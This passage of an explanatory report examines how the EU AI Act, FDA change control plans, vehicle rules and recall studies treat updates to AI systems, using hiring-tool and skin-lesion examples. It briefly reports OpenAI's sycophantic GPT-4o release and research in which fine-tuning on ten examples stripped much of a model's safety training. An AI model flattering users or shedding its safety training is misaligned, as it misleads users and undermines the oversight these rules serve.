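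The Blue Guide therefore requires a new hazard or a higher risk, whereas the AI Act's definition mentions neither. Suppose a vendor retrains a hiring tool and it becomes more accurate for every group of applicants. The retrained tool is probably not a new product under the Blue Guide's criteria. Under the Act, someone could argue that the update has "affected" compliance by improving it. The Act's wording does not rule out that reading, but a regulator has good reason to reject it, because it would penalise improvements and because Recital 128 refers to product law's established notion of substantial modification.

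A substantial modification requires a full new conformity assessment, but the Blue Guide does not require the company to repeat tests or write new documents for aspects that the modification doesn't affect. After the conveyor gets its new motor, for example, the earlier tests of its electrical insulation may well still be valid. This rule is the legal counterpart of change impact analysis and, like that analysis, it saves little work when a model is retrained.

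The Blue Guide is not binding, but a similar definition becomes binding for machines in January 2027, when the EU's new Machinery Regulation starts to apply.

### Who becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a customer, importer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name or trademark on the system, or substantially modifies it and the system remains high-risk. It also becomes the provider if it changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, such as a general-purpose assistant, so that the system becomes high-risk. The new provider takes on all the provider's duties, including the conformity assessment. The original provider is no longer the provider of that specific system, but it remains responsible for the copies it sells to others.

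A retailer in this position will rarely have the vendor's test results or know the model's weaknesses, so the Act requires the original provider to cooperate. Since July 2026, Article 25 has specified that this cooperation includes, where relevant, enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing and validation. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers must not change its system into a high-risk one. As worded, this exemption suits the supplier of a general assistant, but the vendor of a hiring tool probably cannot use it because the tool is high-risk from the start.

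CERRE notes that the Act does not appear to require the customer to tell the original provider about a modification. It is also unclear whether providers must monitor what their customers do, which may be impossible for a company that serves many customers through a programming interface. A provider may therefore have to assist with a change it does not know about. An assessor could check whether the sales contract requires customers to report changes.

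### The retailer's hiring tool

The hiring tool in CERRE's hypothetical case passed a conformity assessment for ranking candidates against a competency profile for entry-level retail jobs. The table applies the two triggers to the retailer's move to promotions, described earlier, and to four smaller changes. Its last column goes further than CERRE, which mostly leaves the four smaller changes open.

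| Change | Who makes it | Trigger in play | Is it substantial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use for promotions, with new data and video analysis | Retailer | Purpose and compliance | Very likely |
| Use for every job the retailer advertises | Retailer | Purpose, perhaps compliance | Unclear, but likely if the vendor limited the tool to entry-level jobs |
| Retraining on the latest 12 months of applications | Retailer | Compliance | Depends on the effect and on what the vendor foresaw |
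| New scoring weights and a lower cut-off | Retailer | Compliance | Probably not, within the range the vendor assessed |
| A new base model | Vendor | Compliance | Likely, unless the vendor assessed the replacement in advance |

The case comes from a series that several of CERRE's member companies supported or contributed to, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. CERRE states that the paper's views are the author's own and that these members bear no responsibility for it. Companies that sell or use AI systems would still benefit from a high threshold for substantial modification.

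**Promotions and video analysis.** The Act lists recruitment and promotion as separate high-risk uses, and CERRE thinks a move from one listed use to another can be assumed substantial. The new data and the video feature may also affect compliance, because nobody has validated the model on them. The retailer could avoid a new assessment only if the vendor's initial assessment had covered these changes.

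As the new provider, the retailer could keep the vendor's evidence on anything the change does not affect, such as the security of user accounts. It would need new evidence that the tool can identify good supervisors and that the video analysis does not, for instance, mark down people with a speech impairment. If the feature inferred emotions from employees' faces, it would probably be illegal whatever the assessment found. The Commission's overview of the AI Act lists emotion recognition in workplaces among the practices banned since February 2025.

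**More job roles.** CERRE considers this case ambiguous because the wider use stays within one listed category, recruitment. The stronger argument seems to be that a tool for choosing cashiers has a new purpose when it ranks accountants, because the vendor assessed it for entry-level retail jobs and the legal definition of purpose includes the specific context of use. The retailer could argue that ranking outside applicants was always the purpose, or that it has modified nothing and merely used the product outside its instructions. The Act's definitions do not make clear where reasonably foreseeable misuse ends and modification begins.

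Routine retraining keeps the system's purpose the same but may shift its performance between demographic groups. If the vendor foresaw the retraining and assessed its likely effects, the change is not substantial. Otherwise, whether it is substantial depends on the size of the shift, and the Act sets no threshold for that.

It also depends on which version the new one is compared with. Suppose the assessed version was right about 80% of applicants over 50, and each monthly retraining lowers that by half a percentage point. No version is much worse than the one before, but after a year the figure is 74%. Since the definition refers to the initial conformity assessment, the retailer should compare each new version with the assessed one as well as with its predecessor.

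**New weights and a lower cut-off.** The vendor supplied the settings page, so it must have foreseen that customers would change the settings. But if it tested only cut-offs between 60 and 75 points, it can hardly claim to have foreseen the effects of a cut-off of 40. A lower cut-off can also have good effects, such as narrowing the gap between men's and women's pass rates. If 40% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants score above 70, and 60% of men and 54% of women score above 60, lowering the cut-off from 70 to 60 raises the women's pass rate from 75% of the men's to 90%. Different weights could just as easily widen the gap, so the vendor should test the weights as well as the cut-off.

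**A new base model.** The new model significantly changes the accuracy of the tool's predictions. Accuracy is one of the high-risk requirements, so the compliance trigger is clearly relevant. CERRE says the answer depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated the update or the exemption for learning systems covers it. The exemption does not fit well, because Recital 128 describes such systems as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", and here the vendor has replaced one model with another. The vendor may have anticipated needing a newer model, but it could not have tested one that did not yet exist. Unless it had specified in advance what the replacement must achieve and how to test it, this change is the most likely of the four to be substantial.

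### Chained systems and live trials

In CERRE's example of a hospital with four connected systems, the supplier of system A declared its update in advance, so the update is probably not a substantial modification. Each system therefore passes the legal test on its own, even though the combined risk to patients may have risen.

The Act deals with this only in part. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any supplier whose AI system, model or service it uses or integrates. The agreement must cover the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. If C's supplier had built A into its product, the agreement could require a warning before each recalibration. But the hospital's own information system connects A to C, and the two suppliers may have no contract with each other. Article 72 requires providers to monitor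 their systems after release and, where relevant, to analyse interactions with other AI systems. C's supplier might discover the problem that way, but only after patients had been exposed to it.

Under the Commission's draft guidelines, several systems can count as one. According to Mondaq, this rule extends to AI agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. The rule helps establish whether the combination is high-risk, but not who its provider is or whether an update to one of the systems counts as modifying the whole. CERRE regards both of those questions as open.

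Live trials are also hard to classify. A vendor might send 5% of its customers' applications to an updated hiring model and compare the results with those of the current version. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. CERRE explains that a regulator could view such a trial either as development or as deployment of a modified system, which might need a new conformity assessment first. On a strict reading, the vendor would have to finish the assessment before collecting any evidence from a staged release. For high-risk systems, Article 60 allows supervised real-world tests as an alternative, but these require a testing plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved.

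### When the duties start, and the missing guidelines

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally have a grace period. The manufacturer can also sell more units of the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. If the design changes significantly after that date, all the high-risk duties apply, including the conformity assessment.

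The grace period gives vendors a reason not to update old models. If a recession makes a hiring tool less accurate, retraining it could end the grace period, while letting it deteriorate would not. The regulation's recitals also contain the phrase "significant change to the design", with no explanation of how this relates to a substantial modification. If a retailer starts using old, unaltered software to decide which employees to promote, the software's purpose has changed but arguably not its design.

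Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification but sets no deadline. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists them among the Commission's planned guidance, and CERRE still described them as forthcoming in mid-2026. They do not seem to have appeared since. The Commission opened a consultation on another item from the list on 16 November 2026, according to its notice *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*.

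CERRE suggests that the guidelines should cover new functions that create or increase risk, and changes that "significantly" affect performance or properties such as bias and robustness. CERRE added the word "significantly". This is practical because almost every retraining changes performance a little, but it could exclude a small change that takes a system below a required level.

CERRE also wants lists of changes that do and do not count, as European guidance on medical-device software already has. Another example to follow is the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. Under that guidance, a company considers whether an update opens a new route for attackers or changes the likelihood or impact of a known risk. Lists would help most with the settings and retraining variants, where reasonable assessors could now disagree.

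### Modified general-purpose models

The test of substantial modification works poorly for general-purpose AI because these systems usually have no initial conformity assessment to compare with. A company that turns a chat system into a tool for filtering job applicants has clearly given it a high-risk purpose. CERRE is less sure about a university whose teachers use one to draft exam questions and sample answers, then grade the students' work by hand. If such uses counted as high-risk, many ordinary customers would become providers.

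Separate rules cover the model itself. The Commission adopted guidelines on them on 18 July 2025, according to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). A company that modifies someone else's model may become the provider of the resulting model if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines use computation as an indicator, so the company counts as a provider if its modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

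Few customers come close to that. Training a language model takes computation roughly proportional to its number of parameters times the amount of text it processes. Suppose a developer trained a model on 10 trillion words and a customer fine-tunes all its parameters on 100 million. The customer has used about a hundred-thousandth of the original computation, and would need over 30,000 times as much to reach a third of the original.

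The threshold is easy to apply and spares small companies from documenting a model they did not build, but it is a poor guide to changes in behaviour. Qi, Zeng and colleagues undid much of a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on ten examples, which took far less than a third of the original computation.

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) observes that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who must ensure that a modified model complies when the changes fall below the threshold for creating a new one. If nobody in the supply chain updates the model's documentation, the Act could fail in its aim of transparency. Rules for high-risk systems may still cover some of these cases. For example, a company that builds a hiring tool on a fine-tuned model has to assess the tool, however little computation the fine-tuning took.

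Companies that modify a model only for internal use may be exempt from the duties of a model provider. CERRE explains that the exemption applies only if the model is not essential to a product or service for others, does not affect people's rights and does not pose systemic risk. If a back-office tool gradually became part of a customer service, the company could lose the exemption without changing the model again.

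The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers sign voluntarily, has a different trigger for updates to the most advanced models. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why they consider a model's systemic risks acceptable. They must update the report if they have reason to believe that this justification no longer holds, for instance because further training or new tools have made the model more capable. If a developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the update before releasing the changed model. Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. This approach is closer to an engineer's than a computing threshold is, because it is based on whether a change may have weakened the justification. But it depends on developers recognising when that has happened, which OpenAI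 failed to do with its sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest AI models, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law does not define "substantially modified", so developers have to decide which updates need a new report. It requires disclosure but, unlike the AI Act's rule for high-risk systems, does not require a new conformity assessment.

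### Software updates for vehicles

Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to cars, which have their own approval rules. UN Regulation No. 156 (R156) covers their software updates in the EU and other places that apply it. Manufacturers need a certified process for managing updates. Before each update, they must check whether it affects the vehicle's type approval, which is the official approval of its design. If it does, they must go back to the approval authority before releasing the update. They must also record software versions, check that each update is compatible with the vehicles receiving it, and ensure that a failed wireless update leaves a vehicle in a safe state or restores the previous version. An update to emergency braking software might therefore need the authority's agreement, while a new radio menu normally would not.

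## Approving changes in advance

A carmaker that releases a few major updates a year can apply for approval each time, but a company that retrains a diagnostic model every month would need twelve approvals a year, and each might take longer than a month. The regulator can instead assess a limited set of future changes at the start, together with the method for testing them. The company can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the method and the results meet the agreed criteria.

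In the United States, a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) sets this out for medical devices. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022, in section 515C of the law that governs medical devices. Staff of the FDA, which regulates these devices, explained in a January 2025 webinar that the section applies to all types of device, not only software.

*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, August 2025) gives the FDA's advice on plans for AI. The detailed rules described here come from the December 2024 edition (FDA, 2024), which has the same title and the same three-part plan. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), a law-firm alert on the August edition, lists much the same topics, including what a plan must contain and when a change still needs a new application.

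The guidance is only a recommendation, but if a company departs from its authorised plan, the FDA will generally treat the device as "adulterated and misbranded" and can seek an injunction or seizure. A company may still drop a planned change, or submit a new application for it instead of relying on the plan.

### The three parts of a plan

In the first part, the description of modifications, the company lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance it should achieve. The company also states how often it expects to update the device and whether every customer will receive the same version. FDA recommends including a small number of specific changes that the company can test. The number matters because changes can combine. If the company can make or skip each of five changes, the device has 2⁵, or 32, possible versions.

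The second part, the modification protocol, sets out how the company will make and test each change. It has four components:

- Data management covers how the company will collect and label new data, and how it will keep the test data away from the people who train the model. The test data should generally come from different hospitals than the training data.
- Retraining covers which parts of the model may change and what starts the process, such as a certain amount of new data or a measured drift.
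- Performance evaluation covers the measures, the statistical tests and the pass marks, all fixed in advance. The company compares each new version with both the original device and the most recent version.
- Update procedures cover how the company will install the change, inform users, revise the instructions and monitor the device afterwards.

The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each change. It also covers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. Suppose a plan allows a company to support a second make of camera and to retrain its model on recent images. Each change may be safe alone, but if the recent images all come from the first camera, retraining could make the model worse on images from the second. The assessment also covers the rest of the device. For example, new software for a ventilator may alter how the hardware behaves.

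The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application for the device. If the company cannot resolve the agency's objections to the plan, it can withdraw the plan and still get the device authorised. The company generally needs to submit a new application to change an authorised plan.

### Changes inside and outside a plan

Three kinds of change may qualify for advance approval. A company can improve the device's performance by retraining on new data of the same type from the same patient population. It can extend the device to inputs from new sources, such as another manufacturer's scanner, or add a limited new input, such as the patient's age. In some cases, it can also offer the device specifically for a subgroup of the original patients after collecting more data on them.

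Every change has to keep the device within its intended use. In general, the device should also stay within its indications for use, the FDA's term for the condition and patients it is meant for. The agency finds most changes to the intended use or indications too difficult to judge in advance. It also considers the device's risk, so it may accept a change for one device and refuse the same change for another.

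One of the six example scenarios in the guidance's appendix concerns software for skin lesions. A hypothetical product of this kind helps dermatologists decide which moles to remove, using photographs from one make of camera. The original version found 90% of cancers in tests. Its plan allows the company to retrain the model on new photographs and to add a second, named make of camera. Each new version must find at least 88% of cancers overall and at least 80% in every skin-tone group, without raising more false alarms than the original.

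| Proposed change | Does the plan cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on new photographs of similar patients | Yes, if the new version meets the criteria | The plan lists it, and the type of input stays the same |
| Accept photographs from the second make of camera | Yes, after tests on that camera's images | The plan names the camera |
| Offer a version specifically for patients over 70 | No | The FDA might have accepted this change, but the plan does not list it |
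| Let patients check their own moles at home | No, and an amended plan could hardly cover it | The intended use is to assist a dermatologist |
| Correct a spelling mistake on the screen | It does not need to | The company would not have needed a new application anyway |

Suppose the company retrains the model, and the new version finds 455 of the 500 cancers in the test set, or 91%, which is slightly better than the original. But it finds only 45 of the 60 cancers on darker skin, or 75%, so it fails. Under the guidance, the company must record the failure and cannot release the update.

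The company may repeat the test only if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan, such as a damaged file of test images. If the test failed because too few of the new training images showed darker skin, a repeat is not justified. Lowering the pass mark to 75% would depart from the plan, and the company would probably need a new application.

Under this rule, a company could train one candidate after another until one passed by luck. If an inadequate model had a 5% chance of passing, and the company tested ten such models independently, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Reusing the same test images creates a different problem, because the team gradually learns which adjustments raise the score on those images. An assessor should therefore check that the protocol limits the number of attempts and controls access to the test data.

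### Automatic updates in the United States and the EU

In the invented plan, people at the company decide when to retrain and whether to release the result. If a device learns online, software makes those decisions. FDA is willing to consider plans for such devices but notes that they are more complex. It suggests that manufacturers set "boundaries or guardrails" for automatic updates and discuss them with the agency before applying. If the device adapts to each hospital, the plan must also state which local conditions justify a change. Each of two hundred hospitals could then have a different version, and good results at one would be only weak evidence that the device works well at the others.

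The EU's AI Act has a narrower provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Under Article 43(4), changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider specified them by the time of the initial conformity assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed this description has to be, and calls the American plan the most developed example to follow.

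The two regimes also differ in who checks the limits on changes. The FDA reviews every plan before the device goes on sale. In the EU, the vendor of a hiring tool assesses it without an outside body, so the vendor can also decide how far the tool may change as it keeps learning. Outside bodies assess many medical devices in the EU, but European device law has no direct equivalent of a substantial modification. It handles changes mainly through those bodies' oversight and the manufacturer's quality system. A manufacturer therefore cannot assume that a plan approved in the United States will satisfy European assessors.

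Under both regimes, the provider has to propose the boundary, and a good one depends on the type of model. Suppose a hiring tool rates applicants on five criteria and adds up the ratings:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅

Suppose a tool scores each applicant by multiplying their rating on each criterion by that criterion's weight and adding the results, and no rating or weight is negative. If the provider allows the tool to move each weight by at most 10% from its assessed value, no applicant's score can change by more than 10%. Someone who scored 70 in the assessed version will score between 63 and 77. The order of two applicants can still change, so the provider would also have to test the effect on the shortlist.

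Small changes to millions of parameters in a neural network can combine into a large change in its output, so the provider can limit the network's behaviour rather than the changes to its parameters. The software runs each newly learned state on stored test cases before using it. If the new state fails, the system keeps the last state that passed. This resembles the performance evaluation in an American plan, except that nobody reviews the results before release. The tests therefore have to cover anything that a person reviewing the update might have noticed.

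Aviation is at an earlier stage. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people or work alongside them. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to adapt the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

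In a 2026 paper on its approach, EASA includes performance monitoring and configuration control in the assurance of AI. Configuration control means keeping track of which version is in use. It is easiest with a frozen model, whose parameters stay fixed after approval, because the approved version stays in use until someone installs another. A model that learned in flight would have a new configuration after every adjustment, and the applicant would have to show that the original evidence still applied to each one.

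### How many devices have plans

Few manufacturers use the American system so far. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis found a plan for only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. They found a list of modifications for 90% of the plans, a protocol for 83% and an impact assessment for 72%. Because they worked from FDA databases, a part missing from the public record may still exist in the confidential application, but a hospital that relies on the public record cannot check it.

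*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports a much higher count, with plans for 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%). Fifteen of those plans were in radiology. This count is hard to reconcile with Dabek and colleagues' total, which would leave only 15 devices receiving plans in 2023 and 2025 combined. The teams may have selected devices differently or defined a plan differently.

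Neither count shows which changes the plans allow, so it is unclear whether manufacturers mostly want to retrain their models, support new equipment or do something else. The low numbers also do not show that plans are unsuitable for AI. Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and suspect unidentified barriers. Some companies may also have no use for a plan because they rarely update their models.

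*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes an update made under a plan. The device, Fibresolve, helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The updated version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease whom the test identifies) and specificity (the share of people without it whom the test clears). No patient's data could appear in both the training and the test set. The developers also had to show that the new version was non-inferior to the previous one in each subgroup of patients, meaning that it was not worse by more than a set margin.

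### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

The main evidence on how AI-enabled devices fail after authorisation comes from a study of recalls. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) checked 950 devices on the FDA's list against the agency's recall database in November 2024. They counted each pairing of a device with a recall number as one event. Sixty devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 events.

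Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the events, and delays or loss of function caused 44. About 43% of the events happened within a year of the device's clearance, roughly double the rate reported for all devices cleared through the same route, 510(k). This route is open to devices substantially equivalent to one already on the market and does not require a prospective trial in patients.

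Lee and colleagues then looked for factors associated with recalls. After adjusting for the type of company, the medical specialty and the period of clearance, they found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). For devices from publicly traded companies, the odds were 5.9 times as high (2.4 to 14.6). Lee and colleagues suggest that pressure from investors to launch quickly may explain this association. Another possible explanation is that large companies sell more units, so more users can discover a fault.

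The study relied on public reports of validation, and the newer devices had been on the market only a short time. It also left out software updates not labelled as recalls, though companies may correct many AI faults through such updates. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the FDA could not confirm the study's numbers. A separate analysis of 903 devices, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls*, likewise found that recalls were more likely when information on clinical studies was missing.

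This evidence does not show whether change control plans make devices safer. Lee and colleagues did not record which devices had plans, and the first plan in Dabek's count dates from the third quarter of 2023, little more than a year before the recall data end. There are also too few plans for a useful comparison. If the 43 devices with plans had the same 6.3% risk of recall as the rest, we would expect about three recalls among them. Even if there were none, that could be luck, since it would happen about 6% of the time at that risk.

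Under a plan for approving changes in advance, the company compares each new version with the original device. If nobody tested the original on patients, passing every comparison shows only that an update is no worse than a device of unknown value. A regulator that approves later changes in advance therefore has more reason to demand good clinical evidence at the start.

### Failures that the plan did not foresee

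Critics can object that a plan tests only for the failures its writers thought of, as OpenAI's checks on its flattering version of GPT-4o did. Reviewers of an ordinary application see the actual update and know what has happened in medicine since the device went on sale, but reviewers of a plan must decide before either is known. For example, a plan approved in 2019 for a sepsis alert would not have included a test on patients with COVID-19.

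The FDA's safeguards partly address this objection. The company must test the properties a change might affect as well as those it is meant to improve, and must test the entire device where applicable. The protocol must also explain how newer data will supplement or replace older data, so that the tests reflect current patients. With such a rule, a sepsis plan written before COVID-19 could have brought patients with the disease into the test set within months.

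The FDA relies on monitoring to catch failures that the tests miss. It expects companies to track adverse events and performance as they make changes, and section 515C allows it to require notification if a device does not work as intended under the plan. Monitoring limits how long a failure lasts, but some patients will have been exposed before it is detected. The FDA would have good reason to allow fewer changes to a device whose errors could kill within hours, or none without a separate review.

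An expiry date would help with assumptions that go out of date. Lee and colleagues propose time-limited clearances, which would lapse unless the manufacturer supplied confirmatory data. Plans could also expire. A company might have to renew its plan every three years, for example, and the reviewers could then add tests for problems that had appeared in the meantime. Renewals would add work for both sides, though, and the plan was meant to reduce that work.

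### Small steps that add up

A series of permitted updates could also turn a device into one that the regulator would never have approved, just as small monthly losses added up for the retailer's hiring tool. This is why the FDA wants each version compared with the original as well as with its predecessor. If the skin-lesion plan allowed a loss of at most two percentage points from the original 90%, no version could fall below 88%. The comparison with the predecessor is still necessary because, if an update raised the figure to 95%, the next could drop to 88% and still pass the comparison with the original. Dermatologists who had come to rely on the better version would then miss cancers.

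A company can check a cumulative limit only as precisely as its test measures performance. If a version finds 88% of 500 cancers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 85% to 91%, so the true figure could be well below the limit. Narrowing the interval to one point either side would take about 4,000 cancers, more than many companies can collect. A fixed set of test images also becomes less representative as cameras and patients change. The company therefore needs the old images to compare versions and new ones to measure current performance.

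Fibresolve's update had to meet the original targets for overall performance, but its developers compared subgroup performance with the previous version's. For a first update, the previous version is the original, but if later updates followed the same rule, performance in a smaller subgroup could fall slightly each time while overall performance stayed on target. A plan can prevent this by setting a fixed minimum for each important subgroup, as the invented skin-lesion plan does.

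The company could also cap negative flips, here meaning the reference cases that the original device got right and the current version gets wrong. Unlike a limit on all changed answers, this cap would not block corrections.

The law also limits how far gradual changes can spread to other products. A manufacturer that seeks 510(k) clearance by comparing its device with one that has a plan must use the version the FDA authorised, before any changes under the plan. It can use a modified version only after the FDA has cleared that version in a later application.
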